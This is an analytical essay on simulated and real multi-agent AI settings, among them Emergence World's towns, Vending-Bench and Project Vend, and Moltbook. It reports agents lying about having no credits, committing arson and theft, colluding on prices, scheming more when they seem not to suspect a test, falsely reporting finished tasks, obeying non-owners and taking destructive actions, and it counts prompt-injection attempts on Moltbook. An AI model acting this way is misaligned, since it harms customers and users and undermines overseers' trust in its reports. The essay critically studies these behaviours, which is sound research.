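The same ten characters live in every town. Flora, for example, is always the resource strategist and Kade always the risk researcher. Each agent's prompt names the model it runs on, but its list of neighbours gives only their names, locations and approximate wealth, so an agent in the mixed town has to judge its neighbours by what they say and do.

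### The five towns after 15 days

The researchers track eleven indicators, including how many buildings the agents visit and how many kinds of relationship they declare. Of these, survival, crime, voting and false claims matter most for comparing the towns. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The crime totals and voting ranges come from Emergence AI's announcement, in which Akkil and colleagues first presented the experiment.

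| Population | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | Confirmed false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 98% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 55–85% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 55–85% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

On the first day, Claude's residents passed a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They eventually added 32 articles to the constitution. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, almost all in favour, which Akkil and colleagues regard as rubber-stamping. Voting closed as soon as a proposal had enough support, so up to three residents may have had no chance to object. However, this could have hidden much dissent only if the objectors were always the slowest to vote.

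Grok's residents all died within about four days. Their first fight began when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. The crime rate alone does not explain the deaths, because Gemini's residents committed crimes at almost the same rate, about 46 a day in both towns, and all ten survived.

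Akkil and colleagues don't report how each Grok agent died, but one of their examples suggests a more mundane cause. Mira, the behaviour analyst, held about 15 credits while telling everyone it was dying and needed one more credit, and never recharged. If others made the same mistake, Grok's town died out partly because its residents didn't look after themselves.

GPT-5-mini's residents committed only two crimes, but they didn't do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese essay on the experiment, describes a town where the residents all discussed plans for working together but none earned a living. A low crime count can therefore mean that agents are peaceful or that they aren't doing much.

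The false claims make Claude's town look less like a model society. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down when it still had credits to spend. The researchers found such cases by having Gemini 2.5 Flash flag suspicious actions in all five towns, then comparing the flagged claims with the record of every payment and vote. The check was necessary because Gemini had also flagged agents that truthfully reported a theft.

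Claude's town recorded no crimes, but its agents made 18 false claims, the most in any town. These represent far fewer separate lies, because a lie told to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 claims originally flagged came from only about six episodes. The researchers excluded 11 of them because they belonged to announced experiments in which agents spread a false claim to see who would believe it. These numbers are too small to establish that Claude lies more than the other models.

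### Two agents and most of the crime

In the mixed town, Claude ran two characters, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three. Akkil and colleagues break down 237 violations by agent:

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
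| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 91% of these violations. However, the announcement gives a total of 352 crimes for this town, 115 more than the paper, and the paper lists 28 arson attacks by Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues don't explain either discrepancy. If other agents committed all 115 additional crimes, Flora and Mira would still be responsible for 61% of the total.

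According to Huxiu, the two had formed an alliance and burned down public buildings together before they fell out. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town, and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Nobody died in the Gemini-only town, so nothing similar happened there. But this is a single case, and a model required to keep a diary about its identity and feelings may well write a dramatic explanation for any vote it casts.

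The mixed town's crime count rose steeply for about ten days and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that few agents remained to commit crimes or suffer them. According to their announcement, seven of the ten residents had died by then, and Mira was gone too.

The survivors tried to rebuild by passing a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall's administrator, a language model that carries out successful proposals, marked it as done, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival, with a welcome protocol and an open letter, somewhat as AI Village's agents had spent days on a contact list that didn't exist. Kade and Lovely wrote the letter when the town had three residents left, so both Claude agents were probably among the survivors.

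### One Claude agent's revenge

Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for a change in an agent's conduct caused by the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intended, depends partly on the agents it lives among. Their best-known evidence is that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but committed some in the mixed one. In the announcement, they write that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". Euronews (2026) also reported that Claude agents contributed to the crime in the mixed town.

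The two Claude agents committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade on one day. By day 10, Flora had twice burned Kade's home, where Kade had to go to recharge. A fire closes a building for four hours, so the attacks endangered Kade's survival. Kade threatened Flora, saying, "You burned my home twice. You burned the Library twice," and then stole from Flora twice.

The change could easily be due to chance. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude-only town and 4,122 in the mixed one. If a single outburst were equally likely during any of these actions, it would fall in the mixed town 69% of the time. Comparing all the Claude agents is fairer. If the other nine residents of the Claude-only town were as active as Kade, a single outburst would still fall in the mixed town 31% of the time.

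Chance is probably not the explanation, though, because Kade had an obvious reason to retaliate and stated it. Nobody burned anyone's home in the Claude-only town, so Kade's conduct may have changed because its circumstances did, while the way it responds to an attack stayed the same. Its retaliation doesn't necessarily mean that it adopted its attacker's values.

Kade did not rob any resident who had done it no harm, start fires of its own or commit more crimes as the days went by. Any of these would have suggested that it had absorbed the town's norms. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived alongside the same arsonists and committed no violations. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis of the town's aggression and scientific output, with four predictions and a probability for each, and it was also building a brick monument to the dead.

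The honesty results don't support a decline either, since none of the 12 confirmed false claims in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine article that quotes several of the experimenters, reports that Claude agents stayed honest in isolation and changed in mixed company, but the confirmed claims don't show that change. Claude's own town had only a handful of lying episodes among ten agents, so the two Claude agents in the mixed town might have told no lies even if mixing had no effect, and their record isn't evidence that it made Claude more honest.

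### Why Grok's agents became peaceful

Grok's agents improved in the mixed town, and their behavior changed far more than Claude's did. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. At the first rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations in 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Gemini's rate fell only from 5.3% to 4.2%, and GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

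Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority, but they call the same town's majority violent when they praise the Claude agents for doing research in spite of it. The first description is more accurate, since most residents committed few crimes. However, it makes the account of Claude's drift harder to believe, because a majority that improved Grok's behavior is unlikely to have taught Kade to steal.

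A drop this large is unlikely to be luck, but the norms of the population are only one possible cause. Much of the violence in the Grok-only town was retaliation. When Blackbox punched Anchor there, Anchor, which also ran on Grok, hit back. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and was fairly peaceful. A quarrel may end if the other agent doesn't retaliate, even if the attacker's attitude to violence hasn't changed.

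Akkil told Shaastra that actions spread through a town, so that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The article gives no figures. Researchers could test this with the logs if they distinguished hitting back from hitting someone else. For example, if Blackbox punches Anchor and Anchor punches back, that is revenge, but if Anchor then also punches Lovely, it becomes more plausible that violence spreads as a norm.

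Grok's violation rate may also have fallen because of the characters it played. Grok ran all ten characters in the Grok-only town, but only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed town. Blackbox, whose instructions include "Take what you can", committed nine of Grok's ten violations. Comparing those three characters in both towns would be fairer, but Akkil and colleagues don't publish that breakdown.

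The Grok-only and mixed towns may have used different versions of Grok. The configuration for the Grok-only town specifies the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, while the mixed town's entry omits this detail. The omission may mean nothing, since the same list also shortens the names of the Claude and Gemini models. If the mixed town used the reasoning version, however, the comparison would be between two different models.

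### Roles, prompts and a single mixed town

Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. Their example is Kade, whose rate was 0.07% when run on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when run on Grok in the Grok-only town. But Kade's neighbours also differed between those towns. The single-model towns provide better evidence, since the same ten characters committed no crimes when run on Claude and 683 when run on Gemini.

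The model doesn't fully explain the characters' behaviour either. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Flora, Mira and Anchor, and Flora's rate was 13 times Anchor's. Flora's instructions to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals" may have encouraged its campaign. But Anchor's instructions recommend physical confrontation, and Anchor hardly used it. Each character had only one model and one history in the mixed town, so nobody can tell how much of its behaviour came from its role, its model or early events.

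The town also makes crime tempting. Every agent has a need called influence, which it can restore by publishing good blog posts or getting a proposal passed. The prompt also suggests asserting social dominance through physical contact. It lists punching and intimidation alongside hugging, then adds that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme crime for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas, but a model inclined to role-play could treat them as cues for how its character should act.

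Every town had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why Gemini committed hundreds of crimes and Claude committed none. But they do make the crime rates hard to apply elsewhere. An office assistant, for example, wouldn't be given a tool for arson with a note about revenge.

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest in its headline, although Akkil and colleagues warn against ranking the models. They chose cheaper versions to keep costs down. For Anthropic they used Sonnet, although it also sells a smaller model, Haiku, while for Google and OpenAI they used a Flash and a mini model. Some of the differences between the towns may therefore come from capability rather than developer. GPT-5-mini's residents, for instance, may have starved because a small model struggled to plan with more than 120 tools.

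The researchers ran each town several times but report only one run of each. They found that the numbers varied while the general character of each town stayed the same. This is some evidence that Claude's town was peaceful and Grok's collapsed for reasons other than luck. It doesn't rule out luck in Kade's case, because a difference of three violations could vary from run to run. The ten agents in each town aren't independent tests, because one arsonist can affect all the others. The evidence on the effect of mixing models comes from one published run of one mixture.

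Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells to businesses, and its announcement ends by calling for "formally verified safety architectures", systems that check an agent's actions against rules before allowing them. Customers are more likely to want such a system if they believe a safe model can learn bad behaviour from the agents around it. The recommendation could still be right. A program that blocked the arson tool would have stopped every fire in these towns, whichever model was running the agents. But it would not have stopped Claude's agents from pleading poverty, because they did that in ordinary messages.

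### Testing the effect of the neighbours

No independent replication or reanalysis seems to have appeared. Akkil and colleagues promise in their paper to release the logs behind its main results, but in June 2026 their company's public code page for the project still listed the record of every tool call as "Coming Soon". With that record, outsiders could resolve the conflicting crime totals, find out how the Grok agents died and compare Blackbox in the two towns.

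The same page announces a second season with larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4) and, again, one mixed town. The new season could show whether more capable agents are better at staying alive. To learn more about the effects of mixing models, the researchers would also need to run several mixed towns and assign the characters to different models in each. If Flora burned buildings both when run on Claude and when run on Grok, for example, the role would be the likely cause.

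Kade's case needs a different experiment, which the platform already supports because operators can make a single agent go rogue. They could have a scripted resident of the Claude-only town burn Kade's home twice and see what Kade does. If Kade robs the arsonist there too, its thefts in the mixed town were probably a response to being attacked, and the other companies' models mattered only because one of them lit the fires. If Kade never retaliates among other Claude agents, even over many runs, the population itself must have made a difference.

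## How far the results carry over to open ecosystems

Microsoft's marketplace, Vending-Bench Arena and Emergence World's towns each had one operator that chose the models, set the agents' instructions and could stop the experiment at any time. An open ecosystem has no such operator, so researchers can't rerun a week of it with one thing changed. But they can compare a simulated business with a real one of the same kind, and Andon Labs has run both.

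### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs published the first Vending-Bench in early 2025 and soon afterwards helped Anthropic open a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic wanted to see how the simulated results would carry over to the physical world, although parts of the shop were simulated too. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

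The simulation showed that an agent can lose track of the facts during a long run, and the same thing later happened in the shop. In one early simulated run, a Claude agent treated a routine daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In the shop, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

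The simulation was much less useful for predicting problems with customers. A formula determined how much the simulated customers bought at each price, so they couldn't ask for discounts. Anthropic's employees could, and they talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told people to send money to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

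Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better cost records and a web browser, in which most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. But the agents still had problems that had little to do with stock or prices. They were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, one of the agents, Claudius, tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee's unsupported claim about a vote also convinced Claudius that another employee, Mihir, was now the chief executive of the business.

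Epoch AI lists the difficulties in Vending-Bench 2 as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs drew on its real deployments when it designed this version, so some of its resemblance to the real shops is deliberate. Simulated episodes that preceded the deployments are better evidence of what a simulation can predict.

The office shop and the Arena also gave opposite results on how agents treat customers. In the second phase of the office shop, Claudius had a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, whose job included stopping it from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. In six Arena runs in 2026, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic. Someone who had seen only the office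 shop would worry about agents giving away stock and could miss the risk of cheating that the Arena raised.

The setting may explain less of this contrast than it seems to. The office shop ran on Sonnet models from 2025, and Andon Labs found that Claude models older than Opus 4.6 often gave ethical reasons for behaving honestly. The instructions also differed, since Andon Labs told the Arena's agents to do "whatever it takes". To isolate the effect of the setting, someone would have to run the same model with the same instructions in both places.

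Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six language models and more than 500 customers, with sales of just over $14,000. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the store's owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that Luna managed hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

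Luna hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches. In the simulation, by contrast, Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty.

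The café's baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. The baristas' common sense limited the damage, which makes the agents look more capable than they would be alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the shops' operator, Andon Labs, also built in protections for the workers, which an agent run by a careless stranger might not offer.

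### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested or is in a simulation. An agent may act on that belief, so a test can make it look better or worse than it would be in use. If it expects someone to grade its honesty, it may be more honest than usual. If it concludes that the customers don't exist, it may see no reason to refund them.

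The best evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from an experiment on scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers explains how they edited the model's written reasoning. The model behaved covertly more often when they removed passages in which it remarked that this might be a test. It did so less often when they took such passages from other transcripts and added them to reasoning that had shown no suspicion. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But neither edit changed the behaviour completely. One possible reason is that deleting a sentence about being tested doesn't remove the suspicion behind it.

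Vending-Bench offers examples of the opposite effect. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 called its schedule "in-game time". A Sky News report carried in V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6* says Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. The company saw this as a second reason for the model's ruthlessness, besides its instructions. Fable 5's remark that it could skip a payment to simulated customers is another example. These cases are weaker evidence than the edited transcripts because nobody ran the same agent without the suspicion that it was in a simulation.

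Suspecting a simulation can push the same model toward collusion or away from it. Opus 4.8 justified a price agreement by reasoning that the simulation allowed it, but in another case it avoided colluding because this was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs also found it reasoning about what punishments might be programmed in. So a researcher who knows that an agent suspected a test still doesn't know which way to correct the result.

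How often agents mention that they might be in a test is a poor measure of how often they suspect it. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 often recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In 2026, Petersson showed a chart, reproduced by AI Engineer, that plots Claude models' misaligned behaviour against how much they talk about being evaluated. Both are scored from 1 to 10, but the axis for talk about evaluation stops at 2.2. Average scores that low could mean that the models seldom suspected a test or that they seldom mentioned their suspicions.

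Andon Labs' slides offer two remedies, making simulations more realistic or putting the agents in the real world. AI Village shows a limit of the second, since agents in the real world may still think they are in a simulation. Gemini 3 Pro, while working on the real internet, wrote in its reasoning that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". Tekofsky reports that late-2025 agents often assumed they were in training or being evaluated. Earlier that year, agents had sometimes made the opposite mistake, believing they were human and planning to attend events in person.

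An agent that mistakes real life for a test, as Gemini did, could do more harm than one that correctly recognises a test. Ignoring a refund request in Vending-Bench hurts nobody, but an agent that thinks a charity worker's inbox is part of a simulation may fill it with invented claims. Gemini's remark alone doesn't show that its belief changed its behaviour. To find out, the operators could give some copies of an agent clear evidence that the people they write to are real, then compare their messages with those from the other copies.

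### Simulated traders and human ones

Simulated markets can also mislead if their traders don't behave like real ones. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* tests this by repeating a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade an imaginary good. Each buyer knew only the most they could pay, and each seller only the least they could accept. Economic theory predicted a price of $2.00 and six trades a round, and Smith's traders came close by the fifth round.

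*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* replaced the people with 11 buying and 11 selling agents and ran each market ten times. In the table of fifth-round results below, "typical distance" is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 7 cents | Not given |
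| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 23 cents | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 31 cents | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 56 cents | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4's agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without closing the deal, so many profitable trades didn't happen. The human figures come from one group, while each model's figures are averages over ten markets, and another group of people might have traded less smoothly. Even so, GPT-5.4 mini's prices were more than three times as far from $2.00 as the human traders' prices.

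These results also make simulated cartels harder to identify. Agents that never settle on a competitive price can charge more than the competitive level without colluding, even though economists often take such prices as a sign of collusion. The emails in Vending-Bench Arena are valuable evidence because they show agents agreeing on a price.

Another difference concerns customers who can't judge what they are buying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets where a seller diagnoses the customer's problem and then sells the repair, as a garage does. Half the customers have a small problem and half a big one. A cheap repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive repair costs 6 and fixes both. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. Under one rule, the garage must charge for the repair it actually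 carried out.

Suppose a working car is worth 10 to its owner, and a broken car is equally likely to need a cheap repair that costs the garage 2 or an expensive one that costs it 6. A garage that charges 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong repair, and the customer gains 10 − 5 = 5 on average. A garage that charges 4 and 6 earns 2 on the cheap repair and nothing on the expensive one, so a selfish owner always does the cheap repair. The customer then pays 4 and gets a working car half the time, for an average gain of 5 − 4 = 1. Both price lists average 5, so a customer has to look at the garage's profit on each repair to see which garage to trust.

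Erlei and Meub found that customers' agents running on GPT-5.1 focused mainly on low prices. Compared with people in an earlier laboratory study, the agents entered the market much more often and paid lower prices, but bought from fewer sellers. The rule that helped in the garage example and letting customers remember which seller had treated them badly both worked less reliably than they had with people, and often had the opposite effect. Making sellers liable for unsolved problems did bring every customer into the market.

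Bansal and colleagues suggest adding reviews to the Magentic Marketplace. This study gives a reason to test whether reviews help agents instead of assuming they do. But customers in this study's markets could learn only from their own purchases, and every agent ran on the same model. Public reviews, or customers running on several models, might work better.

### What a single operator leaves out

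Project Vend's second phase suggests how much variety a shared scaffold can remove. Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and it counts this among its most effective changes. In an open market, only some shops might have such an instruction, and those without it would probably sell metal cubes at a loss.

Running agents on the same model can also remove safeguards. Seymour Cash was supposed to correct Claudius's mistakes but ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Before Anthropic rewrote their prompts, the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A manager running on another company's model might have objected sooner, but AI Village's contact list shows that agents from different companies can also agree on something false.

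Unlike the fixed attacks in Microsoft's marketplace, the tricks that Project Vend's customers tried changed over time, from requests for discounts to an attempt to buy gold bars below market value and resell them at a profit. The customers also got bored, which probably improved the shop's finances. Anthropic therefore let *Wall Street Journal* reporters take over from them, and the reporters found their own ways to get free goods. A shop's record can improve because its agent has become harder to fool or because fewer people are trying to fool it.

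Many testbeds also run the bare model, while a commercial product may add safeguards. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found the model somewhat less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but says that its safeguards close the gap in practice. It also ran a one-week public bug bounty for working injections. A test that runs fixed attacks on a bare model can underestimate the product's robustness because the safeguards are missing, or overestimate it because nobody revises the attacks.

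Most testbeds have no courts, fines or lasting reputations. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar agreements anyway. Andon Labs' sales were simulated, so the agreements could not lead to prosecution or customer lawsuits. Real penalties might lead a company to forbid such agreements in its agent's instructions or block them in its scaffold. Penalties would have less effect on an operator that uses a false name or works from a country that doesn't enforce the law.

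Identity checks are just as important. In the shop, a few messages from an employee led Claudius to accept the wrong person as chief executive, but the real overseers were nearby and took back control. An agent that deals with strangers needs a way to verify who is giving it an order. Most testbeds provide this without anyone noticing, because the server tracks which agent sent each message.

### Few runs and short-lived models

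Five runs are common in this field, partly because each run can be long and expensive. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance of never seeing it in five independent runs is (1 − p)⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that five clean runs can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

That is why June's five Arena runs couldn't settle whether GPT-5.5 always refuses cartels.

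| Independent runs without the behaviour | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Seeing a behaviour once doesn't show how often it occurs. If it occurs in one run out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. This range assumes independent runs, so the ten agents in one of Emergence World's towns count as one run.

A test can miss rare failures that would happen often in a much larger open market. Suppose one deal in a thousand goes badly wrong, independently of the others. A market with 186 deals, as many as in Project Deal's real market, would have an 83% chance of having no such failure. A market with a million deals a day would have about a thousand.

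A striking story can also mislead readers about how often something happens. Reports on July's Arena round featured GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor and then undercut it by one cent. Across all the runs, however, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. The one-cent story is therefore a poor basis for comparing Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in counts doesn't establish that Opus 5 is five times as prone to breaking truces, because several of those breaches may belong to one dispute.

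Models also change faster than researchers can study them. AI Village used 19 models in its first nine months, and Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning its goals for spreadsheets. Newer models aren't always better, so researchers can't adjust an older model's results by assuming steady progress. Opus 4.8, for example, lost far more money to fraudulent suppliers than Opus 4.7, released only weeks earlier.

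Old results keep some value when a new model appears, because people keep using cheap or familiar models. In an open market, the newest agents will meet many older ones. A seller who knows how to fool a 2024 model can keep doing so as long as some customers' agents run on it.

### Moltbook, an open setting full of people

Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, came closer to an open ecosystem than any of the testbeds. It is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write posts and comments and people are only supposed to read. Owners connected their own agents and chose their instructions and models. In a talk on the marketplace, a member of Bansal's team mentioned recent forums where agents could talk freely as a reason research on agents' interactions had become urgent.

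Even on Moltbook, the agents were less varied than one might expect, because most used OpenClaw, a free scaffold that anyone can install. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security company Wiz also reported that an exposed database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and until it fixed the database, outsiders could change other accounts' posts.

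*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure how much people steered what happened on Moltbook. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post regularly, and a person who tells it to post disrupts that pattern. Li traced six episodes that had attracted wide attention, including the founding of a religion and declarations of hostility towards humanity, back to the accounts that started them. None of the accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had the irregular timing that suggests human involvement, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify.

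Timing is indirect evidence of human influence. An agent could post irregularly because its computer was sometimes switched off. The method would also miss the influence of a person who wrote a dramatic character into an agent's instructions and left it to post on schedule. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat Moltbook's most famous posts as examples of what agents do when left to themselves.

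Prompt injection also appeared outside the laboratory. Simula Research Laboratory found hidden instructions to other agents in 506 of the 19,802 Moltbook posts it examined, or about 2.6%. This figure counts attempts, whereas Microsoft's experiment measured how often a planted instruction succeeded. Estimating the danger to an ordinary user requires both numbers for the same agents, but these two studies cover different agents and attacks.

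Agents showed less sign of changing one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents adapted very little to those they interacted with and developed no lasting leaders. In AI Village, by contrast, one agent's false belief occupied all four agents for days. One likely reason is that the Village's agents shared a goal and read the same chat, while agents on a huge forum can post without needing anything from one another. A market would fall between the two, since buyers have to take sellers' answers seriously but usually don't share a project with them.

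*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) was much smaller than Moltbook but allowed closer observation. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with agents that had lasting memories, email and chat accounts, and control over files and programs on their computers. The researchers made ordinary requests but also tried to cause trouble, and they could change their approach as they learned how the agents responded.

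The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, took destructive actions on their own systems and accepted false identities. Unsafe habits also spread between agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed it hadn't, much as agents in AI Village had claimed to win games. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary owner would encounter one. But the cases show that such failures can occur with real tools and people who adapt, and that an attacker may only need to talk to the agent.

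### What testbeds are good for

A testbed can be useful without predicting how often something will happen. Smith's experiment showed that traders who each know only their own limits can reach a competitive price, and economists could then study which rules help them do so, even though the experiment didn't predict share prices. The Magentic Marketplace can similarly show how agents that habitually accept the first offer would reward fast sellers.

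Testbeds are also well suited to comparing rules. A market operator can run the same customers and sellers with and without a waiting period for offers. Both welfare totals may be wrong, but if they are wrong by similar amounts, the difference between them can still be informative. The difference becomes unreliable if the testbed omits something that affects only one of the rules, such as real sellers learning to send misleading offers just before the deadline. Repeating the comparison with several models and scaffolds would help show how fragile the result is.

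A test needs even less realism to show that a failure is possible. If a company says its agent would never join a cartel, one documented case refutes the claim. Claudius's onion contract likewise showed that an agent can agree to something illegal without noticing, though nobody knows how often this happens. A test in which nothing goes wrong, however, is only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

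In open settings, observers often can't tell what happened. Researchers could check the claims of BazaarBench's sellers against the simulator's records, but on Moltbook they can't always tell whether a post came from an agent or a person. Testbeds also let researchers try things that would be wrong to do to strangers. Microsoft could test attacks that redirected every payment without anyone losing real money, whereas AI Village's kindness emails annoyed real programmers. As Bansal argues, people should understand agents' biases before letting the agents make important decisions. Waiting for evidence from open markets would mean learning from real customers' losses.

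Andon Labs runs both simulated and real vending machines, so it could measure part of the gap between simulated and real results. It could put the same model, with the same scaffold and instructions, in charge of both for several months and count the same failures in each, such as sales below cost, unpaid refunds and payments to fraudulent suppliers. The simulation might predict bad purchases well but be a poor guide to how often the model gives gifts to persuasive customers. Developers would then know which simulated results to rely on and which to check in a real shop.
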